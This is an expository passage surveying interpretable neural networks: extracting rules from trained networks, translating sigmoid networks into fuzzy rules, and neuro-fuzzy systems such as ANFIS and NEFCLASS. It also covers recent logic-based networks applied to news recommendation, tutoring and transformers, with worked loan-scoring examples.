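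Some recent results look stronger but come from models that are easier to analyze. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from classifiers for linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. On two collections of such items, PubMed and Cora, 31 rules reached a fidelity of 99.9% and 77 rules reached 90.7%, respectively. An earlier method needed 153 rules to reach 69.7% on PubMed. But these classifiers have no activation functions between their layers, so the layers are equivalent to a single layer, as in the lender's linear network. The results are therefore weak evidence about networks whose depth matters.

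In *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) trace layer by layer the activity that each input produces in a deep network, record it as a path, and merge the paths into one tree. Their prototype also handles image networks. Because each path comes from a particular input, the tree covers new inputs only as far as they follow paths already in it.

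### Explaining the network or replacing it

A rule explains a network in the strict sense if it holds for every input that meets its conditions, as the rules for the unit with inputs $a$ to $d$ do. Craven notes that any network with yes/no inputs and a fixed set of classes has a complete list of such rules, because it has a finite number of possible inputs. There may be far too many exact rules to find or read, but they always exist for these networks, so *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) goes too far in contending that extracting rules after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". The paper instead trains networks whose units correspond to logical formulas from the start, in a logic where truth comes in degrees.

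Checking whether a proposed rule always holds is also hard, as Barceló and colleagues showed for sufficient reasons. Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that the problem is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, whether the rule uses ranges of single features, weighted sums of features or M-of-N conditions.

Faster checks exist, but they reject some true rules. Stephen Gallant's method, which Craven describes, calculates the possible range of the output the same way as Levey's test for guaranteed decisions, and has the same weakness. Sebastian Thrun's later version narrows the ranges by also working backwards from the output, but it too can reject true rules.

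A tree with 90% fidelity does not meet the strict standard. It is a second classifier that usually gives the same answers as the network. If a lender uses the network to make decisions and the tree to explain them, the tree's rule will lead to a different decision in about one case in ten, so it cannot be the reason for the network's decision in those cases. Even when the two agree, the network may have relied on other features.

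The lender could instead let the tree make the decisions, and its rules would then be the real reasons for them. On Craven's six tasks, the extracted trees were 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the networks. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracted rules from five networks that were 95.1% to 96.3% accurate, and the rules were 92.6% to 94% accurate. A decision tree trained directly on the same data was 84.4% accurate, so the network was useful for finding good rules even if the rules then replaced it.

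## Fuzzy rules and neuro-fuzzy networks

Every condition in the rules so far either holds or fails. If a rule requires an income of at least £30,000, an applicant with £29,999 fails it completely. A fuzzy rule's conditions can hold to a degree, which makes it a closer match for a neural network, whose internal values also change gradually. Some researchers translate an ordinary trained network into fuzzy rules. Others build a *neuro-fuzzy network*, whose units stand for fuzzy sets and fuzzy rules from the start, so that training adjusts the rules themselves.

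### How fuzzy rules produce an answer

Each value belongs to a *fuzzy set* to a degree between 0 and 1, which is given by the set's *membership function*. For "high income", the degree might be 0 up to £20,000 and then rise in a straight line to 1 at £60,000. An income of £50,000 is "high" to degree 0.75. If "low" means "not high", the same income is "low" to degree 0.25.

These degrees describe how well a word fits and need not be probabilities, but *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons* (Duch, 2004) shows that they can be. Suppose a cinema admits people aged 16 or over, and the cashier estimates ages by eye. The probability that someone is at least 16 rises smoothly with the estimate, as a membership function does. If the cashier's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one year, a sigmoid matches this curve to within about 1%.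 For an estimate of 17, the exact probability is 84% and the sigmoid gives 85%. A sigmoid unit can therefore represent a crisp threshold applied to an imprecise measurement.

Suppose a lender combines four fuzzy rules, each with a score out of 100, to assess an applicant with an income of £50,000 and two missed payments. The degree to which missed payments count as "many" rises evenly from 0 for none to 1 for five, so two missed payments are "many" to degree 0.4 and "few" to degree 0.6.

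| Rule's conditions | Strength for this applicant | Rule's score |
|---|---|---|
| Income high and missed payments few | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 | 90 |
| Income high and missed payments many | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 40 |
| Income low and missed payments few | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 50 |
| Income low and missed payments many | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 | 0 |

In the widely used Takagi–Sugeno method, a rule's strength is usually the product of the degrees of its conditions. The output is the average of the rules' scores, weighted by strength:

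$$\frac{0.45\times 90+0.30\times 40+0.15\times 50+0.10\times 0}{0.45+0.30+0.15+0.10}=60 .$$

Some systems use the smallest degree as the strength instead of the product, which would give this applicant a score of 55. The wording of the rules therefore does not fully determine the score.

An average can also hide disagreement between rules. *Additive Fuzzy Systems* (2018) treats the output as the mean of a probability distribution, which also has a variance. In the loan example, the rules' scores have a standard deviation of 30 points around the answer of 60. A single rule with a score of 60 would give the same answer with no disagreement.

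Fuzzy rules can represent interactions. For exclusive-or, let a switch with value $x$ be "on" to degree $x$ and "off" to degree $1-x$. Two rules give a score of 1 when one switch is on and the other is off, and two more give a score of 0 in the remaining cases. The output is $x_1(1-x_2)+x_2(1-x_1)$, so the local weight of the first switch is $1-2x_2$. This weight changes from +1 to −1 as the second switch goes from off to on. The reason is clear from the rules, since turning the first switch on raises the score to 1 when the second is off and lowers it to 0 when the second is on.

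### Translating a sigmoid network into fuzzy rules

In *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* (1997), Benítez, Castro and Requena proved that networks of a certain class are exactly equal to systems of fuzzy rules. Their proof depends on a property of the sigmoid function, $\sigma$. Suppose two features contribute $x$ and $y$ to a hidden unit's total, and let $a=\sigma(x)$ and $b=\sigma(y)$. The sigmoid converts log-odds into a probability, so $a/(1-a)=e^x$ and $b/(1-b)=e^y$. Adding $x$ and $y$ multiplies the odds:

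$$\frac{\sigma(x+y)}{1-\sigma(x+y)}=e^{x+y}=\frac{a\,b}{(1-a)(1-b)} .$$

Solving for $\sigma(x+y)$ gives

$$\sigma(x+y)=\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)} .$$

The right-hand side combines two degrees into one, and Benítez and colleagues named this operation the *interactive-or*. For degrees of 0.8 and 0.7, the result is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90. For 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5. The table compares the interactive-or with the usual fuzzy "and", which multiplies the degrees, and a common fuzzy "or", $a+b-ab$.

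| Degrees | "And" | "Or" | Interactive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The name "interactive-or" is slightly misleading, because the operation resembles "or" only when both degrees are above 0.5. Mantas, Puche and Mantas (2006), in *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks*, illustrate this with someone rating a car's features. An ordinary "and" gives the car a low overall rating if any feature is bad, and an ordinary "or" gives it a high one if any feature is good. With the interactive-or, good features reinforce each other to raise the rating, bad features reinforce each other to lower it, and good and bad features offset each other. A feature rated 0.5 doesn't change the overall rating.

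The operation extends to any number of features, so it covers a whole hidden unit. Writing it as $\circledast$, and using the earlier symbols for weights and biases, we get

$$s_c=b_c+\sum_j u_{cj}\,\big[\sigma(a_j)\circledast\sigma(v_{j1}x_1)\circledast\cdots\circledast\sigma(v_{jn}x_n)\big] .$$

Each bracket is the strength of one fuzzy rule, with one condition for each feature and a constant condition for the bias. The outgoing weight $u_{cj}$ is the rule's conclusion. The network multiplies each conclusion by its rule's strength and adds the results. The Takagi–Sugeno method also divides this sum by the total strength, but the network does not. A network with 20 sigmoid hidden units can therefore be rewritten as 20 fuzzy rules that together give exactly the same score as the network for every input.

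The same construction fails for ReLU units. Suppose the two contributions to a unit's total are 2 and −1, or 2 and −3. Applying a ReLU to each contribution separately gives 2 and 0 in both cases. But the unit outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so no operation on the separate ReLU values can recover the unit's output.

### Later translations

Even with sigmoid units, the conditions can be hard to put into words. A sigmoid reaches 0.9 when its input is about 2.2, so one might read a condition as "this feature is greater than about 2.2 divided by its weight". If a feature only takes values from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.5, the condition becomes "greater than about 4.4", which no input can satisfy. Castro, Mantas and Benítez addressed this in *Interpretation of artificial neural networks by means of fuzzy rules* (2002). Their rules use conditions that fit each feature's range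 and a new operator to combine them. They also analysed what the biases do in the rules.

They also considered networks with two or more hidden layers. The sigmoid identity holds for a unit in any layer, so units in the second hidden layer can become rules too. This gives a chain of rules in which the later rules have hidden units as their conditions, as Fu's rules did. Substituting one layer into another removes the hidden units but leaves nested conditions that are no easier to read.

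Mantas and colleagues describe a different exact translation, which Kolman and Margaliot published in 2005. It has $2^m$ rules for a network with $m$ hidden units. Mantas and colleagues reduced this to two rules, one for each class, whatever the size of the network. They first add a constant 1 to each input for the bias and scale the resulting vector to length 1. A hidden unit's total then depends only on the length of its weight vector and the angle between that vector and the scaled input. The smaller the angle, the more similar the input is to the weights. Each of the two rules has one condition per hidden unit, such as "the input is similar to the weights of unit 1".

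Mantas and colleagues tried this on a network with two hidden units that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. It classified 80.2% of the 192 test cases correctly. Roughly, the rule for "diabetes" requires the input to resemble the weights of unit 1 and not those of unit 2. To interpret this rule, they looked for large weights that differed between the units. Unit 1 had large positive weights on blood glucose, body mass index and family history, so they took its weights as a prototype of someone with diabetes. Unit 2 had a positive weight on insulin and a large negative one on age, and they took its weights as a prototype of someone without diabetes.

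### Whether the black box is gone

Benítez and colleagues wrote that networks "will no longer be seen as black boxes" once people can interpret them as fuzzy rules. An exact translation has 100% fidelity to the network, which is a clear advantage over most extracted rules. But it may not be easier to understand than the original network, for example when a two-class network has 784 pixels as features and one hidden layer of 64 sigmoid units.

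| Translation | Number of rules | Conditions in each rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benítez and colleagues | 64 | 784, one per pixel |
| Kolman and Margaliot | $2^{64}$, about 18 billion billion | 64, one per hidden unit |
| Mantas and colleagues | 2 | 64, one per hidden unit |

(These counts leave out the conditions for biases.)

Each condition in the two-rule version compares the image with a list of 784 weights, although this version looks by far the simplest. In the diabetes example, the two rules need all 21 of the original network's weights and biases. The useful part of that interpretation came from inspecting the weights, which doesn't require the rules. Inspecting them is manageable with eight features and two hidden units. Mantas and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, dividing the methods for understanding networks into approximations, which simplify a network but lose some accuracy,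 and exact descriptions, which offer the "same comprehension, but with other words".

With the interactive-or, a condition that holds to degree 0.8 contributes $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, to the hidden unit's total, and one that holds to degree 0.2 contributes −1.39. The fuzzy rule therefore contains the same information as the weighted sum, on a different scale. Each hidden unit was already a small single-layer network with named features, so its incoming weights were readable before the translation. People lacked a short description of what the unit responds to, and the fuzzy rule for a polysemantic unit doesn't provide one, because it describes the same mixture of features exactly.

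Exact translations are still useful for designing new models and for applying results about fuzzy systems to neural networks, or vice versa. For example, *Extended neuro-fuzzy models of multilayer perceptrons* uses the interactive-or to show that a new kind of network is equivalent to a fuzzy system. But Duch warns that a large set of fuzzy rules is often as opaque as a neural network. Duch prefers crisp rules applied to uncertain inputs, partly because the effect of making an input less certain is easier to understand.

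### ANFIS

The best-known neuro-fuzzy network is the *adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system*, or ANFIS, which Jang introduced in 1993. It is a Takagi–Sugeno system arranged as a network. *A Physics-Informed Neuro-Fuzzy Framework for Quantum Error Attribution* (2026) lists its five layers, with bell-shaped Gaussian curves as the membership functions:

$$\mu(x)=e^{-(x-m)^2/(2w^2)} .$$

Training can adjust both the centre $m$ and the width $w$. Suppose the "low" and "high" income sets have centres of 2 and 6 and widths of 2, in units of £10,000. The sets for "few" and "many" missed payments have centres of 0 and 3 and widths of 1. To keep the example short, the network has only two rules, where $x$ is income and $y$ is the number of missed payments:

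- if income is high and missed payments are few, the score is $1+0.5x-y$
- if income is low and missed payments are many, the score is $-2+0.2x-0.5y$

For an applicant with £50,000 and one missed payment, the layers compute the following.

| Layer | "High and few" rule | "Low and many" rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Degree of each condition | 0.88 and 0.61 | 0.32 and 0.14 |
| 2. Strength (product of the degrees) | 0.54 | 0.04 |
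| 3. Share of the total strength | 0.924 | 0.076 |
| 4. Share × the rule's own score | 0.924 × 2.5 = 2.31 | 0.076 × (−1.5) = −0.11 |

The fifth layer adds the two results to give a score of 2.20.

According to *Fuzzy Neural Network Performance and Interpretability of Quantum Wavefunction Probability Predictions* (2025), training combines ordinary least squares with backpropagation. While the fuzzy sets stay fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the rules' formulas, so least squares can find the best values for those numbers. Backpropagation, which passes errors back through the network, then adjusts the centres and widths of the fuzzy sets.

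Each rule contains what looks like a small single-layer network, but the 0.5 in the "high and few" rule is not the full effect of income on applicants like this one, because increasing the income also changes how strongly each rule applies. For this applicant, the average of the two income weights, using the shares in the table, is 0.48. The shift towards the "high and few" rule adds 0.28, so the local weight of income is 0.76. The weight in a rule is a feature's exact effect only where that rule has nearly all the strength.

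Verbal summaries of ANFIS rules can leave out the formulas in the rules. The framework for quantum error attribution gives the example that if two measurements are both "high", the conclusion is "bug". This summary is convenient for a programmer, but in the kind of ANFIS the paper describes, each rule ends in a formula with a weight for every input.

### NEFCLASS

Detlef Nauck and Rudolf Kruse developed NEFCLASS (neuro-fuzzy classification) in the 1990s. Its rules end in a class instead of a formula, for example "if income is high and missed payments are few, approve". The network has a layer of features, a layer of rules and a layer of classes. Each connection from a feature to a rule has a fuzzy set instead of the single number used in an ordinary network. A rule's strength is the lowest degree to which any of its conditions is met, and the network outputs the class with the strongest support.

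Training first creates rules from the examples. Suppose an approved applicant's income is "high" to degree 0.75 and "low" to degree 0.25, and their missed payments are "few" to degree 0.6 and "many" to degree 0.4. NEFCLASS picks the set with the highest degree for each feature and adds the rule "if income is high and missed payments are few, approve" if it doesn't already have it. It then keeps the rules that perform best, up to a limit the user sets.

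Training then adjusts the fuzzy sets. If the new rule should have applied more strongly to this applicant, training moves or widens the set for "few missed payments", because that condition's degree of 0.6 determines the rule's strength. All the rules share the same sets, so "few missed payments" still means the same thing in every rule after the change.

### Too many rules and overlapping sets

The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of features. If ten features each have three fuzzy sets, such as "low", "medium" and "high", there are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 combinations. An ANFIS with a rule for each combination would need 11 numbers in each rule's formula, about 650,000 in total. No one could read a network that large, even though every unit in it has a name.

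NEFCLASS avoids most of these rules by creating only those that fit at least one training example. With 1,000 examples it can create at most 1,000 rules, and the user's limit can reduce that number much further. But a rule that mentions all ten features is still long, so later methods also shorten the rules. *HyperANFIS* (2026) describes one recent approach that keeps the most important rules and removes similar ones, and another that allows each rule to leave out some inputs. *KANFIS* (2026) builds its rules from an additive structure. If every rule used one feature, the ten features would need only 30 rules. However, if the conclusions of these one-feature rules are added together, the rules form an additive network, which cannot compute exclusive-or.

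The other problem is that the words can lose their ordinary meaning during training. Training moves the fuzzy sets to reduce the network's error, which doesn't depend on whether "low" still means low. In the ANFIS example, "low" and "high" income started with centres at £20,000 and £60,000. Training might move them to £44,000 and £40,000. An income of £50,000 would then be "low" to degree 0.96 and "high" to degree 0.88. The predictions might be excellent, but anyone who took the words in their usual sense would misunderstand the rules.

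Designers therefore limit how the sets can change. NEFCLASS can require the sets to stay in order, so that the centre of "low" never passes the centre of "high", and can require a value's degrees of membership in neighbouring sets to add up to 1. Other systems require every possible value to belong at least to some minimum degree to one set, so that no input falls into a gap between sets. These limits can make a network less accurate because they exclude some settings that would reduce its errors. *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* states more generally that people can check and understand every part of a fuzzy system only if its designers observed certain constraints.

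### Networks of "and" and "or" units

Several recent networks replace rule formulas with units that compute "and" and "or". *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) uses a layer of "and" units followed by a layer of "or" units. The weight from an input to an "and" unit lies between −1 and 1. A weight of 1 means the input must be present, −1 means it must be absent, and 0 means it does not matter. During training, a unit might have weights of 0.80 on "ball", −0.65 on "green" and 0.15 on "heavy", which is hard to put into words. After training, an algorithm replaces each weight with whichever of −1, 0 or 1 increases the error least. In this example the weights might become 1, −1 and 0, and the unit would stand for "a ball that is not green".

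The paper compares this network with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which also learns rules but ends with a layer that takes a weighted sum of them. The results are F1 scores averaged over five divisions of the data.

| Task | Neural logic network: F1 | Rules | RRL: F1 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 8.0 | 100% | 313.6 |
| Chess endgame | 99.3% | 9.2 | 99.5% | 461.8 |
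| Monk's second problem | 79.2% | 18.6 | 95.3% | 101.0 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1% | 6.8 | 98.9% | 35.0 |
| Wine | 94.4% | 29.4 | 95.6% | 38.6 |
| Adult income | 65.4% | 69.2 | 80.3% | 2,855.2 |
| Balance scale | 57.5% | 94.2 | 73.9% | 691.6 |

In tic-tac-toe, the task was to tell from the final board whether X had won. The neural logic network found exactly the eight winning lines. For Monk's second problem, an artificial task with 15 known rules, it recovered about half of them. The balance-scale task is to compare weight times distance on the two sides, and a network of this kind can express that only by listing all 625 cases. For adult income, even the neural logic network's rules are long, with 22.5 conditions on average. (RRL's score on that task is also ten points higher than that of XGBoost, which is surprising enough to raise doubts about whether the scores are comparable.)

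Perreault and colleagues also found that different training runs can produce different rules with the same accuracy. One run on tic-tac-toe replaced the two diagonal rules with "if a diagonal has no O on it, X has won". This was correct for every board in the data, but nobody would explain the game that way. For kidney disease, they combined five trained networks and found four rules that classified all 400 patients correctly. One was "if the patient has diabetes, then the patient has chronic kidney disease". This was true of those 400 patients, but many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. Perreault and colleagues present the rules as suggestions for further research.

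### Predicting which news articles people read

In *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks*, Innerebner, Bartl and colleagues (2026) trained a deeper network of "and" and "or" units to predict which articles people would click on. They intended its rules to help editors see what drives the recommendations. They measured its AUC on data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet* and from Microsoft News.

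| Method | *Ekstra Bladet* | Microsoft News |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy network | 0.693 | 0.581 |
| Decision tree | 0.604 | 0.581 |
| NRMS, an ordinary neural network for news | 0.555 | 0.655 |

The fuzzy network did much better on the Danish data, which had more features about readers and articles. This network keeps its fractional weights, so Innerebner and colleagues get readable rules by deleting every connection with a weight below a threshold and treating the rest as full strength. The resulting formula contained an average of 175 "and", "or" and "not" operations at a threshold of 0.4, and 27 at 0.6. Without a penalty during training that encourages units in the same layer to differ, the formula at 0.4 had more than 5,000.

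At a threshold of 0.55, the researchers extracted six rules from a network trained on the Danish data. The rule with the largest weight requires an article to be less than a day old, unless it belongs to a particular category. Three others are always true, because the alternatives they accept include "not between 30 minutes and an hour old, or not more than a day old", which holds for any article. The remaining two are identical and exclude only articles between 30 minutes and an hour old. The six rules amount to two, and both are about age. In a separate test, the AUC fell from 0.692 to 0.600 when the researchers trained the network without age, which supports the idea that age matters most.

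Because the fuzzy network's weights are fractions, a rule that is always true can still affect it, but deleting and rounding the weights removes that effect. At thresholds above 0.8, the extracted formula gave every article the same answer. The crisp rules therefore only approximate the network, even though its units are logical operations. Like rules extracted from an ordinary network, they may not match the network's behavior.

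### Fuzzy rules for a tutoring system

In *Human-Readable Neuro-Fuzzy Networks from Frequent Yet Discernible Patterns in Reward-Based Environments*, Hostetter, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested fuzzy rules with students on a probability course. Their network determines whether a student should solve the next problem alone, study a worked example or solve the problem with the tutoring program. It uses 142 features, such as the number of hints a student has requested. The researchers trained it on records of 2,421 earlier students.

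In the previous method, every rule had a condition for each of the 142 features. The new method removes conditions that rarely hold or that tend to occur alongside many others. In a small example, this reduced seven rules with four conditions each to two rules, one with four conditions and one with three. Before removing any conditions, the method adjusts the fuzzy sets in a way meant to preserve how strongly each rule applies, so that the sets do not drift too far.

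They randomly assigned 225 students to one of four versions of the tutor and analysed the results of 173. One version used an ordinary deep network, and another used rules extracted from such a network with ECLAIRE, which the previous section describes.

| Version of the tutor | Average number of rules | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| New fuzzy network | 286.8 | 9.7 |
| Previous fuzzy network | 269.8 | 142 |
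| Rules extracted with ECLAIRE | 2.1 | 330.8 |

The four groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned, and students with the new fuzzy network finished training about 38 to 43 minutes sooner than the other groups. The shorter rules therefore did not visibly make the teaching worse.

The fuzzy rules are shorter, and each is much easier to read than a rule from ECLAIRE, the smallest of which had 26 inequalities. For example, one fuzzy rule applies when a student has had few hints, performs about average on the current problem and often uses De Morgan's law correctly. But the 287 fuzzy rules have about ten conditions each, or nearly 2,800 in total, compared with about 700 for ECLAIRE. Several fuzzy rules can also apply to the same student at once, so a teacher might have to combine many of them to explain a decision.

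The choice of conditions is also weak evidence of which features matter most for teaching. Hostetter and colleagues select conditions by how often they hold and how distinctive they are, before the network has learned which action is best. A common and distinctive condition can therefore stay in a rule even if it makes little difference to the decision.

### Fuzzy rules and large language models

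Nobody seems to have translated the weights of an existing large language model into fuzzy rules. The interactive-or does not fit most of these models because their hidden units rarely use the sigmoid. GPT-2 Small, for example, uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that can give the same output for two different totals. Even if the translation worked, each of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 hidden units would need a rule with 768 conditions, or about 28 million conditions in total. These conditions would also refer to other hidden values instead of named features.

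Two papers use fuzzy logic with language models, but neither shows what the model's weights do. *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge* (2025) combines fuzzy logic with a language model to assess clinical skills. *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025) uses a language model to write fuzzy cognitive maps, which are diagrams of cause and effect.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) builds fuzzy logic into a transformer before training. The hidden units in the transformer's feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers, compute operations on fuzzy sets. This made the model slightly worse at grammar until the researchers added units that keep track of earlier words. Some of these units learned to detect words that permit another word later in the sentence, as "not" permits "any" in "I did not see any". Each of them kept its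 information just long enough to reach the later word.

Every fuzzy unit in this transformer performs a named operation, but only some units have a recognisable meaning. An "and" unit is easy to interpret when its inputs are "high income" and "few missed payments", but here the inputs are hidden values. Training also became unstable unless some units remained ordinary GELU units, which the fuzzy rules do not describe.
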